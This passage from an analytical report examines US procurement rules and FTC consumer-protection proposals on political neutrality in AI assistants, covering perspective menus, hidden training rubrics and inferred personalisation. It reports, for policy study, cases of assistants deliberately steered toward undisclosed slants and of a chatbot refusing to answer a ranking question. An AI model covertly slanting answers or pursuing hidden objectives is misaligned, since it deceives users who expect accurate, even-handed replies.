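An executive order instructs agencies, so it affects companies through their federal contracts. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, 120 days to explain how this should work. Its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), three weeks late, on 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures and set up a way for staff to report answers that violate the principles.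 New contracts for language models must include the principles. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, before extending those contracts at the latest. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

Agencies must ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy; a "card" or similar document that summarises the model's training, risks and test scores; guidance for users; and a channel for complaints about biased answers. They don't have to ask for the system prompt, but it is on a longer list of items they may request, along with content filters, bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. An agency that asks only for the required items could therefore buy a model without seeing its system prompt,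 the instructions most likely to reveal a deliberate slant.

Vought's memorandum gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias test. Anthropic's even-handedness test uses such pairs. The memorandum doesn't specify a passing score, which topics are political, or who should grade the answers. A vendor can choose a test on which its model does well, as long as it discloses the method when an agency asks.

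The optional list also includes customisable instructions, which a customer can add to a model's own system prompt. Vought presents them as a governance tool. They are also the easiest way for an agency to give all its staff an assistant with the same political perspective, and the memorandum does not limit their political content.

Agencies should make these requirements "material" to eligibility and payment. This supports termination for default (ending a contract because the vendor broke it) if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor must first get a reasonable period to fix it. If the agency then ends the contract, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service.

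### The exception for judgements that users request or can see

The order doesn't define "prompted by" or "readily accessible". It doesn't define "end user" either, so the term could mean a civil servant drafting a letter or a member of the public using an agency's website.

Another part of the White House order suggests a lenient reading, under which a vendor can sell a slanted model if it is open about the slant. That part describes the neutrality principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments", and lets vendors comply by disclosing the system prompt, evaluations or other documents. But under the memorandum, vendors give their documents to the agency. A purchasing officer might have the system prompt on file while the user doesn't know it exists, and it would be hard to call the slant readily accessible to that user.

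The exception applies only to ideological judgements, so a reply written through a political lens still has to be truthful. For example, the right-lens reply on the minimum wage in the opening section left out the disagreement among studies. An agency could fault that reply under the truth-seeking principle, even if the user had asked for a conservative answer.

The ban also covers only judgements that developers encode intentionally. If a model leans left only because of its training text, its developer hasn't broken this part of the rule. Someone could still argue that such a model isn't a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool, since that phrase contains nothing about intent.

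If an economist at an agency picks "libertarian" from a menu, the text fairly clearly allows libertarian judgements, because choosing the option is a way of prompting for them. It is less clear about judgements that the label doesn't reveal. For example, the instruction behind "libertarian" might also favour one party's candidates, which the economist didn't ask for. A strict reader might also object to a "progressive" setting that argued for diversity programmes, because the sentence about dogmas contains no exception. But under that reading the exception would apply to very little, so the drafters probably didn't intend it.

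If the agency's managers preset the lens so that all staff get answers favouring the administration's policies, the staff haven't prompted the slant. The judgements might still be readily accessible to them if a notice beside each answer named the viewpoint and linked to the instruction. If nothing on the screen revealed the lens, the exception wouldn't apply, but the ban might not apply either. It restricts "developers", and managers who fill in a box for custom instructions are not obviously developers. Vought's memorandum covers every model an agency buys, however the agency modifies it later, but the contract terms bind the vendor. The rules therefore leave unclear whether an agency may slant its own assistant. A private employer that presets a lens for its own staff is outside the rules unless it is supplying the assistant to the government.

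A default called "balanced" is even harder to assess if the vendor trained it with an undisclosed rubric (a list of criteria for grading answers). Users can't see the rubric and didn't ask for it, so the exception can't protect any ideological judgements it contains. The vendor would say it contains none, people whose views it leaves out would disagree, and neither the order nor the memorandum has a test for deciding who is right. This gap affects far more answers than the others, since every assistant has a default and most have no menu.

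Whether the order's ban on intentional judgements covers answers tailored to a user's inferred politics depends first on what the developer intended. If OpenAI didn't mean ChatGPT's memory to produce the slight partisan effect found in the Princeton audits, the ban doesn't cover it. A company that deliberately matched its answers to users' guessed politics would have to argue that their past remarks had "prompted" the match. Somebody who mentions a gun show hasn't prompted a conservative answer about taxes in the ordinary sense of the word, but in software everything a user types is a prompt, and the order doesn't specify which meaning applies. A visible notice, such as "answering with your conservative views in mind", would give the company a better claim to the exception.

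### How the Energy Department applied the rule

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, answers some of these questions for the department's contracts. The letter is dated 8 May, about eight weeks after Vought's deadline, and comes with a clause for contracts in which AI is a predominant part of the purchase. The department excluded its management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories, because applying the policy to research is complicated.

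Under the clause, a system's default responses must not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology or viewpoint "absent a user's explicit request for a particular perspective". The words "explicit request" fit a perspective that the user selects and rule out one guessed from the user's history. The letter's definitions repeat the order's exception for judgements that are readily accessible to the user, but the clause omits it. A contractor that slanted the default responses and posted a notice about it could therefore break the contract while arguably complying with the order.

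| Case | Order and memorandum | Energy Department's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Lens the user picks | The exception covers it, at least for judgements the label reveals; the facts must stay accurate | The exception covers it |
| Lens an agency presets | Unclear; depends on whether users can see it and whether the agency counts as a developer | A breach if the contractor sets it; unclear if the department adds it |
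| "Balanced" default with an undisclosed rubric | Unclear; depends on whether the rubric contains ideological judgements | A breach if the answers favour a viewpoint, whatever is in the rubric |
| Inferred personalisation | Unclear if deliberate; an accidental tilt probably falls outside the ban on intentional judgements | A breach if it promotes a viewpoint, because the user made no explicit request |

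The department's standard is also stricter because even an unintended slant can violate it. The clause mentions intention only where it forbids partisan framing in replies to general informational questions. In the terms used earlier for "neutral", the order's ban on encoded judgements mostly concerns aim, while the clause mostly concerns how the assistant treats each side.

The clause is also very broad. An accurate answer about whether human activity is warming the planet puts one viewpoint at a disadvantage, and an energy department can expect such questions. The contractor must also supply factual, grounded answers, and the clause has no rule for when the two duties conflict, although no sensible official would want false balance in a scientific briefing.

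Contractors must test their systems for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and recheck compliance every year. The clause describes the tests as "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", so it is unclear who writes them. If the department finds a material failure, it notifies the contractor in writing, and the contractor has a set period to fix the problem at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or pursue termination.

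### The political map in the government's own wording

DEI is the only ideology Trump names in the order, and he calls it "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of those that distort AI. All three of the order's examples concern race or gender. One image generator changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Another AI model refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third model's answer was that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

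People on the left and right could agree that a request for historical Vikings should produce historically plausible ones. They would disagree much more about Trump's definition of DEI, which lists the distortion of facts about race and sex alongside the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Both sides would object to distorting facts, but psychologists study and debate unconscious bias, and a truthful answer to a question about hiring might have to discuss the evidence for it. A vendor could reasonably wonder whether that answer would count as truth-seeking or as dogma.

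In the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the chair of the Congressional Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Caucus describes the same ideas as rooted in the "unfinished promises of our Constitution". For these legislators, the order labels a mainstream principle a dogma. Conservatives would probably make the same complaint about an order that required neutrality and gave "Christian nationalism" as its only example. The phrase "such as" leaves room for dogmas of the right, but the order gives vendors only one example to use when deciding what to test first.

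Vought's memorandum repeats the neutrality principle almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". This makes the wording more even-handed, but it doesn't change the order, which still binds agencies. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, included the example again in a draft contract clause it published in March 2026.

The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), forbade manipulating responses in favour of dogmas "such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". It also dropped the exception for users, so contractors could not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements even when a user asked for them. Read literally, this would have ruled out a menu of political lenses. Another provision would have stopped a system from refusing work because of its maker's policies, so declining political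 questions would not have been a safe way for a vendor to stay neutral either.

GSA replaced that draft with a revised version on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two. The revision dropped the DEI example and the ban on refusals but made the neutrality duty stricter, requiring contractors to "ensure" compliance where the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. It also listed ways of introducing bias, including fine-tuning, retrieved documents, system prompts and other configuration choices. A company would use much the same methods to build a lens.

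GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), a single duty to use "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity replaced all the neutrality requirements. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, which let the agency act before formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a law firm's summary, gives 6 November as the planned date for adding the clause to GSA's main schedule of contracts.

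The clause still lets the government run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The word "unsolicited" preserves part of the user exception, since a user who picks a political perspective has solicited answers from it. It wouldn't protect a slant that the vendor disclosed but nobody requested.

| Text | Ideology named | Exception for users |
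|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | DEI | Judgements they prompt or can readily access |
| Memorandum, December 2025 | None | Same as the order |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | DEI | None |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | None | An explicit request for a perspective |
| GSA final clause, September 2026 | None | No neutrality duty; tests look for "unsolicited" content |

China's government specifies the viewpoint it favours. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Both rules apply whatever the user requests. A Chinese company couldn't offer a lens that argued for ending the Communist Party's rule, even if it labelled the option clearly. The American order instead specifies a disfavoured viewpoint,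 covers only government purchases and lets users ask for something else. Vought's optional list allows agencies to ask whether a vendor has altered a model to comply with another government's regulations, such as China's.

### The administration's case and its critics

Trump argues that AI will influence how Americans learn and get information, and that its answers become less accurate if developers build social agendas into it. He says the government therefore has an obligation not to spend public money on such models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet released with the order, describes the policy as protecting Americans from outputs driven by ideology "at the cost of accuracy". The order also told the budget office to allow for technical limits, leave vendors room for different approaches and, where practicable,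 avoid demanding trade secrets such as model weights.

Much of this is reasonable. Any customer may specify what it wants to buy, and a public agency serves people who voted for both parties. Most of the tests described earlier also found that popular assistants lean left, which is better evidence of slant than the order's three anecdotes. Those results support testing for slant in general, but not choosing one ideology as the example. They also don't show that developers intended the lean, and the order bans encoded judgements only when they are intentional.

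Companies objected mostly to the contract terms. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the firms with major complaints about the June draft, including its Unbiased AI Principles. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, said the principles were infeasible to implement. It asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise that government customers share responsibility for how a model behaves. The point about customers is sound, although software sellers have an obvious interest in lighter duties, because an agency can slant an even-handed model after the vendor delivers it, as the preset lens shows.

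The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, argued that the June draft would put nearly every language model in violation, because it banned intentionally embedding ideological judgements through methods such as the selection of training data, and all developers select their data intentionally. This overstates the problem, because a developer can select data intentionally without having a political aim. The association argued more convincingly that a small company building on someone else's published model can't find out why the original developer chose its data, so it can't prove that nobody had a political aim.

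The association was also worried about secret tests. Under the June draft, GSA could judge a model with its own benchmarks and had to reveal them only when it relied on them to take action against the contractor. A vendor might try in good faith to be neutral and still lose its contract because an official understood "neutral" differently. Another agency or the next administration might interpret it differently again. The association cited the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as a sign that arbitrary decisions are a real danger. It has filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in that case.

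A vendor facing such a test, much like a person using a "balanced" assistant with a hidden rubric, can't see how somebody else has defined the middle. The association accepts that secrecy has a purpose, since companies that know the exact questions can train their models to pass them. It proposed that the government describe its criteria in general terms when both sides sign the contract, and not change them afterwards. That would tell a vendor whether "neutral" meant equal treatment, equal space or something else, without revealing the questions.

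Critics of the earlier drafts were relieved by the final version. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. She thought the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the neutrality requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears that officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks even the duty to prioritise accuracy leaves an administration some room to push a political agenda, though much less than the drafts did.

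The final clause also reduces vendors' financial risk by capping their liability for taking a model out of service at 25% of the value of the affected order. But it lets GSA suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with the problem. Contractors must still hand over documents about their testing against the Unbiased AI Principles on request, and GSA had no power to cancel the principles. Vought's memorandum still requires an agency that buys an assistant under the new clause to put its own neutrality terms in the contract, and those terms may differ from the Energy Department's.

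## When a label counts as a promise to consumers

The purchasing rules protect government agencies, but other users have to rely on consumer law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. If a company labels its default "neutral" and the answers favour one party, the FTC could in principle treat the label as a false product claim, like an inflated mileage figure in a car advertisement.

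### The deception test

The FTC explained its test in a policy statement of 1983. To win a case, it must establish three things:

1. The company made a representation, omitted something or followed a practice that gave customers a certain impression.
2. That impression was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it.

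An express claim is one the company states outright, such as that a scanner detects weapons. An implied claim is one that people infer. Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's Office of Policy Planning, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the FTC can rely on its own reading of an advertisement only if the implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement itself. Otherwise it needs outside evidence, such as a survey of what people took the words to mean.

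The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who was fooled, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) points out. It is enough if the claim would probably mislead a "significant minority" of consumers, a phrase from the FTC's recent AI proposal quoted in National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*. The FTC normally presumes that express claims are material, because companies rarely advertise things they think customers don't care about. It doesn't presume this about some implied claims.

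The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for ordinary people to take literally. The line between puffery and a factual claim isn't always clear. The 1983 statement is attached to a decision about the Ball-Matic, a fuel-saving device for cars. In its complaint, the FTC disputed both a promised saving of 20%, which a test could check, and the vaguer claim that the device was an important or unique invention.

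### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on a draft that applies this test to AI. The commissioners had voted 2–0 to publish it. The draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would explain how the agency intends to enforce Section 5. It would not create new legal duties, according to Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026).

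The FTC argues that AI companies have told customers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers therefore expect accuracy, and the agency says they accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. Whatever its motive, a company that deliberately steers answers towards another objective is likely to deceive users if they neither requested nor expect that objective and the company doesn't disclose it.

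The main example is a developer who secretly trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in its factual answers. Other examples involve "equity" and quietly avoiding politically inflammatory topics. The FTC excludes hallucinations, which are false statements that models produce because of technical limits.

Companies can avoid liability through disclosure, but the FTC sets a high standard. The notice must dispel the idea that the system "is designed to give the best answer possible". A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough, and a notice that appears once and then remains only in fine print probably isn't either. The more a design would surprise users, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

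The draft originated in Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025 to limit state regulation of AI. He gave the FTC 90 days to explain when Section 5 preempts (overrides) state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. He singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which he said could force models to produce false results. The act required companies to protect people against algorithmic discrimination. It never expressly required ideological bias, as Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the FTC's previous chair, adds that Colorado had repealed and replaced the act by the time the FTC published its draft, almost four months late.

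The FTC also objects to Colorado's replacement law, under which a developer may be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the agency seems concerned that developers will alter outputs, for example in hiring or lending, to reduce this risk. The FTC says that if developers don't tell users about the changes, complying with Colorado law is no defence to a charge of deception.

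That may be true, but it doesn't show that the two laws conflict. Both Sayyed and Moriarty point out that a company can follow Colorado's law and disclose that it does, which is all the FTC asks. The dispute has little direct bearing on perspective settings, since Colorado's law covers decisions about people rather than answers about politics, but it helps explain why the FTC's examples are about equity and discrimination.

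The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of its proposed statement by early December 2026. After comments closed on 31 July, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported that the agency had given no date for a final version. DiResta still called it a proposed statement in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, a podcast recorded in the autumn. In the meantime, Section 5 applies to AI companies.

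### Whether "neutral" is a claim or mere praise

xAI advertises Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and the FTC cites the phrase as evidence of what companies promise. Sayyed calls it puffery. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, agree, since nobody can meaningfully measure whether a chatbot seeks the truth. TechFreedom is a think tank that generally opposes government control of online speech.

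The nearest precedent for "balanced" comes from television. In 2004 the campaign group MoveOn.org asked the FTC to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". The agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined, saying there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news". Szóka and colleagues think the same reasoning covers AI. However, Muris's decision not to investigate was not a court ruling that such slogans are always lawful.

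"Neutral" is harder to classify. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposal Warns Businesses On Accuracy Of AI Output* lists it among the words that could create liability if a company quietly pursues another aim. But the word has several meanings, as an earlier section showed, and a company accused of breaking its promise could defend itself with whichever meaning its assistant satisfies. Context may narrow the choice. The FTC considers an advertisement as a whole, and "neutral" suggests something more definite on a menu than in a slogan. Placed between "progressive" and "conservative", it suggests that the option favours neither.

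The table gives one reading of how easily evidence could show various labels to be false. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Wording | Could evidence show it to be false? | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Truth-seeking" | Hardly | None that would settle the matter |
| "Balanced" | Only after someone fixes its meaning | A survey of what users expect |
| "Neutral", on a menu of political lenses | Possibly | A survey, then an audit of answers |
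| "Gives both sides equal space" | Yes | Word counts |
| "We never train it to favour a party" | Yes | Training instructions and system prompts |
| "Equal shares of each party's voters call it fair" | Yes | Ratings from those voters |

The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague. The FTC can check a company's claim to be "neutral" if the company defines the term and publishes its test, but a company that only uses the word can call it puffery. Sayyed would limit the FTC to claims it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. That would make enforcement more predictable, but the FTC could do almost nothing about the least informative labels.

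### Whether a lens label is adequate disclosure

Moriarty reads the draft as allowing a company to make its chatbot as "woke" as it likes, provided it doesn't expressly or implicitly claim otherwise. A label such as "progressive" fits that condition well because it discloses the slant. The user also chose the viewpoint, so an answer that argues from it serves the user's objective rather than a hidden one.

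The label discloses only the viewpoint, though. People who choose "conservative" expect conservative values and emphasis, not wrong figures. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the right-leaning fact-checking bot judged true headlines less accurately than the left-leaning one. If a company knew about a gap like this and sold both bots as equally reliable, buyers would not learn about the extra errors from the word "conservative." The FTC would still have to show that the gap came from a deliberate choice, such as putting the bot's politics ahead of accuracy, because the draft excludes ordinary technical mistakes.

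A label on a settings page may also be too easy to forget, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's recall results suggest. A label beside every answer would come closer to the persistence the FTC wants. Even then, a committed conservative might take "conservative" to mean the best answer available, and a notice must dispel that impression. A cautious company could add a line such as "This answer argues from a conservative viewpoint and may leave out opposing points."

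The FTC's theory applies more naturally to inferred personalisation, which is neither labelled nor requested by the user. If a company secretly tilted answers towards each user's presumed party while advertising a neutral assistant, users would have no way to know. The small tilt that Princeton researchers measured in ChatGPT would make a poor test case, because there is no evidence that OpenAI intended it and it may be too small to affect anyone's choice of assistant.

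### One case taken through the test

The following case is invented, and the reasoning is analysis, not settled law. A company sells an assistant with three settings, "Progressive", "Neutral" and "Conservative". Neutral is the default, and the company promises on its website that this setting "favours no side". But the company's training rubric rewards answers that mention job losses from a higher minimum wage and penalises answers that mention reduced poverty. A user on the default setting asks about raising the minimum wage to $17. The reply gives the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of 700,000 lost jobs but leaves out the 400,000 people the increase would lift out of poverty.

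**Representation.** "Favours no side" is an express claim, and the menu makes it more specific. The company might say that the phrase is puffery, or that it meant only that the assistant endorses no candidates. The FTC could respond with a survey. If it showed the website to 1,000 people and 400 of them expected the default to include each side's main argument, that 40% would probably count as a significant minority.

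**Likely to mislead.** The number in the reply is accurate, so any deception would lie in the difference between the promise and the rubric. With the rubric as evidence, the FTC does not have to decide whether the minimum wage should rise, or even how a fair answer would read. Without it, the agency would have to audit the answers, and the company could produce a different audit with a better score. A remark about "editorial priorities" in the terms of service would not correct a prominent promise to favour no side.

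The FTC would start from its presumption that express claims are material. The company could answer that most people bought the assistant for email and computer code, since politics appears in only a few per cent of conversations. The agency could cite the popularity of the Facts Only version in Chopra and colleagues' news app as a sign that many users care about unslanted text. Szóka and colleagues point out that if the company had promised neutrality only because the government demanded it from contractors, the FTC couldn't presume that customers cared, because the wording would not reflect the company's own view of what sells.

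On these facts the FTC would have a reasonable case, mostly because of the rubric and the sentence on the website. If the website contained only the word "neutral", the case would be much weaker. If the slant also came from the training text by accident, the case would probably fall outside the draft's theory. A company that makes a specific, checkable claim would still need a reasonable basis for it.

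### The government as a judge of viewpoints

The company could also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices. This is the main objection to the draft in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The three campaign groups ask readers to imagine an agency announcing that newspapers have implicitly promised the truth. Any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim would then have to change its editing or print a permanent disclaimer, which almost everyone would call censorship.

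The groups also dispute the idea that steering distorts an original, accurate model. After its first stage of training, a model has learned patterns in text but is a poor assistant. Developers make it useful by choosing which answers to reward, so the FTC has no unaltered version to compare it with. This is a strong objection to a general duty of accuracy. It is weaker when a company has described its own choices falsely, as in the invented case, because the FTC would then compare the model with the company's promise.

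Moriarty similarly reads the FTC's legal analysis as applying to statements about AI models, not to statements the models produce. Arnold & Porter expects the agency to defend itself in a similar way, by saying that it is pursuing misleading commercial statements. Szóka and colleagues reply that the FTC "cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity".

They base this on the difference between commercial speech, which proposes a sale and gets less constitutional protection, and non-commercial speech such as journalism. They regard most chatbot answers as non-commercial, except where, for instance, a hidden payment influences a product recommendation. They also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court wrote that governments have no business correcting private speech they consider biased. That case concerned social media feeds,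 and Sayyed notes that the court did not decide how the principle applies to training an AI model.

In one of TechFreedom's own examples, the FTC sued Agora Financial over a book that promised to reverse diabetes. A federal court would not judge the book's medical theories, but it found the advertising misleading where it called the method "scientifically proven" to work in 28 days, since nobody had tested it. The case suggests that a court could likewise decline to judge a chatbot's political answers and still act on a false statement about how the company trained it. "Gives both sides equal space" could be such a statement, though "balanced" alone probably couldn't, for the reason Muris gave.

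Szóka and colleagues also argue that the FTC's remedy is unconstitutional, because the government can't make speakers call themselves biased or disparage their own products. Sayyed takes the narrower position that the agency may expect a factual description of a system's aims, but not the government's disputed account of them. Under that approach, the FTC could expect a company to say "this option argues from a progressive viewpoint" but not "this company puts ideology before accuracy."

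TechFreedom would leave the problem to competition, since users can put the same question to several assistants and compare the answers. Sayyed agrees that competition matters, but says alternatives aren't enough when a practice is undisclosed and hard to detect. In an experiment by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, many participants failed to recognise the bias of a deliberately partisan chatbot. This supports Sayyed's point, because people who don't notice a slant have little reason to try another assistant.

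### Which kinds of steering the FTC would pursue

Sayyed supports more of the draft than most of its critics do. He agrees that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5, that a good motive doesn't excuse deception, and that fine print can't cure a prominent false impression. But he thinks the FTC has assumed what it should prove. The 90% figure may show that people rely on chatbots, but it doesn't show what they believe about training. He writes that the agency's evidence that companies secretly distort facts is one news story about an employee's remarks.

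He also objects that the FTC's examples of ideology all lean in the same political direction, and that the draft exempts some refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why. When an undisclosed safety rule blocks a request, the user also doesn't get what they asked for. He thinks the FTC should treat all hidden objectives the same way, whatever their politics, and act only where it can prove that consumers expected something else and that the difference was material.

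In a speech quoted in The New Republic's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, Vice President JD Vance warned that the progressive creators of almost every powerful model would embed their worldview in its answers, "with the possible exception of Elon Musk". Yet in the New York Times test, changes made by Musk's company, xAI, moved many of Grok's answers to the right while the company was promising "political neutrality". An agency that applied the draft's theory evenly would have to examine that promise too. The joint commenters also argue that a future FTC could use the same power against models whose answers about climate science or vaccines it disliked.

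Civil-rights and consumer groups reject the assumption that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw the draft. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center writes that the agency's position contradicts more than a decade of research on AI systems.

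A correction can make a model more accurate. In an invented example, 80 of 100 loan applicants from one neighbourhood would repay. A model trained on prejudiced lenders' decisions approves only 50 applicants, all of whom would repay. It also correctly refuses the 20 who would default, so it gets 70 decisions right. After a correction, it approves 78 of those who would repay and 5 of those who would default, so it gets 93 right. Corrections can also reduce accuracy, as with the image generator that changed the race of Vikings. Finding out whether a particular correction helps requires testing, and the FTC can't settle the question by calling the correction "equity".

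The same problem affects neutral defaults. Many popular assistants lean left in tests, and a company that retrains its model to remove the lean is also steering it. If every undisclosed adjustment were suspect, the company would have to disclose its attempt at balance as prominently as another company's attempt at persuasion.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, wants the FTC to go further. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), it asks for labels on answers that rely heavily on media controlled by hostile governments. It says that users click on the sources in AI search summaries only 1% of the time, so a list of links does not inform most of them. A label about sources is easier to check than one about neutrality, although someone must still decide what counts as heavy reliance. The FDD's argument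 also seems to apply to domestic sources. For example, users of Truth Social's search tool had no notice that its answers relied so heavily on Fox News.

### Missouri's letters about presidential rankings

States have their own laws against deceptive practices, and Missouri's attorney general tried to use one a year before the FTC's proposal. *State AGs and Mark Twain Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use* (2025) describes letters the office sent to AI companies in July 2025 about a test in which six chatbots were asked to rank presidents. Several put Trump last, and one refused to answer. The office suggested that the companies might have violated the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act by making misrepresentations.

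The theory has an obvious gap because a ranking of presidents is largely opinion, and the state could not prove any placement wrong. Missouri would have needed to identify a promise the companies had made about how their chatbots form such judgements, then show that it was false. The refusal would be the hardest answer to challenge, unless the company had promised that its chatbot would answer every question. The attorney general does not appear to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or any findings from the inquiry.
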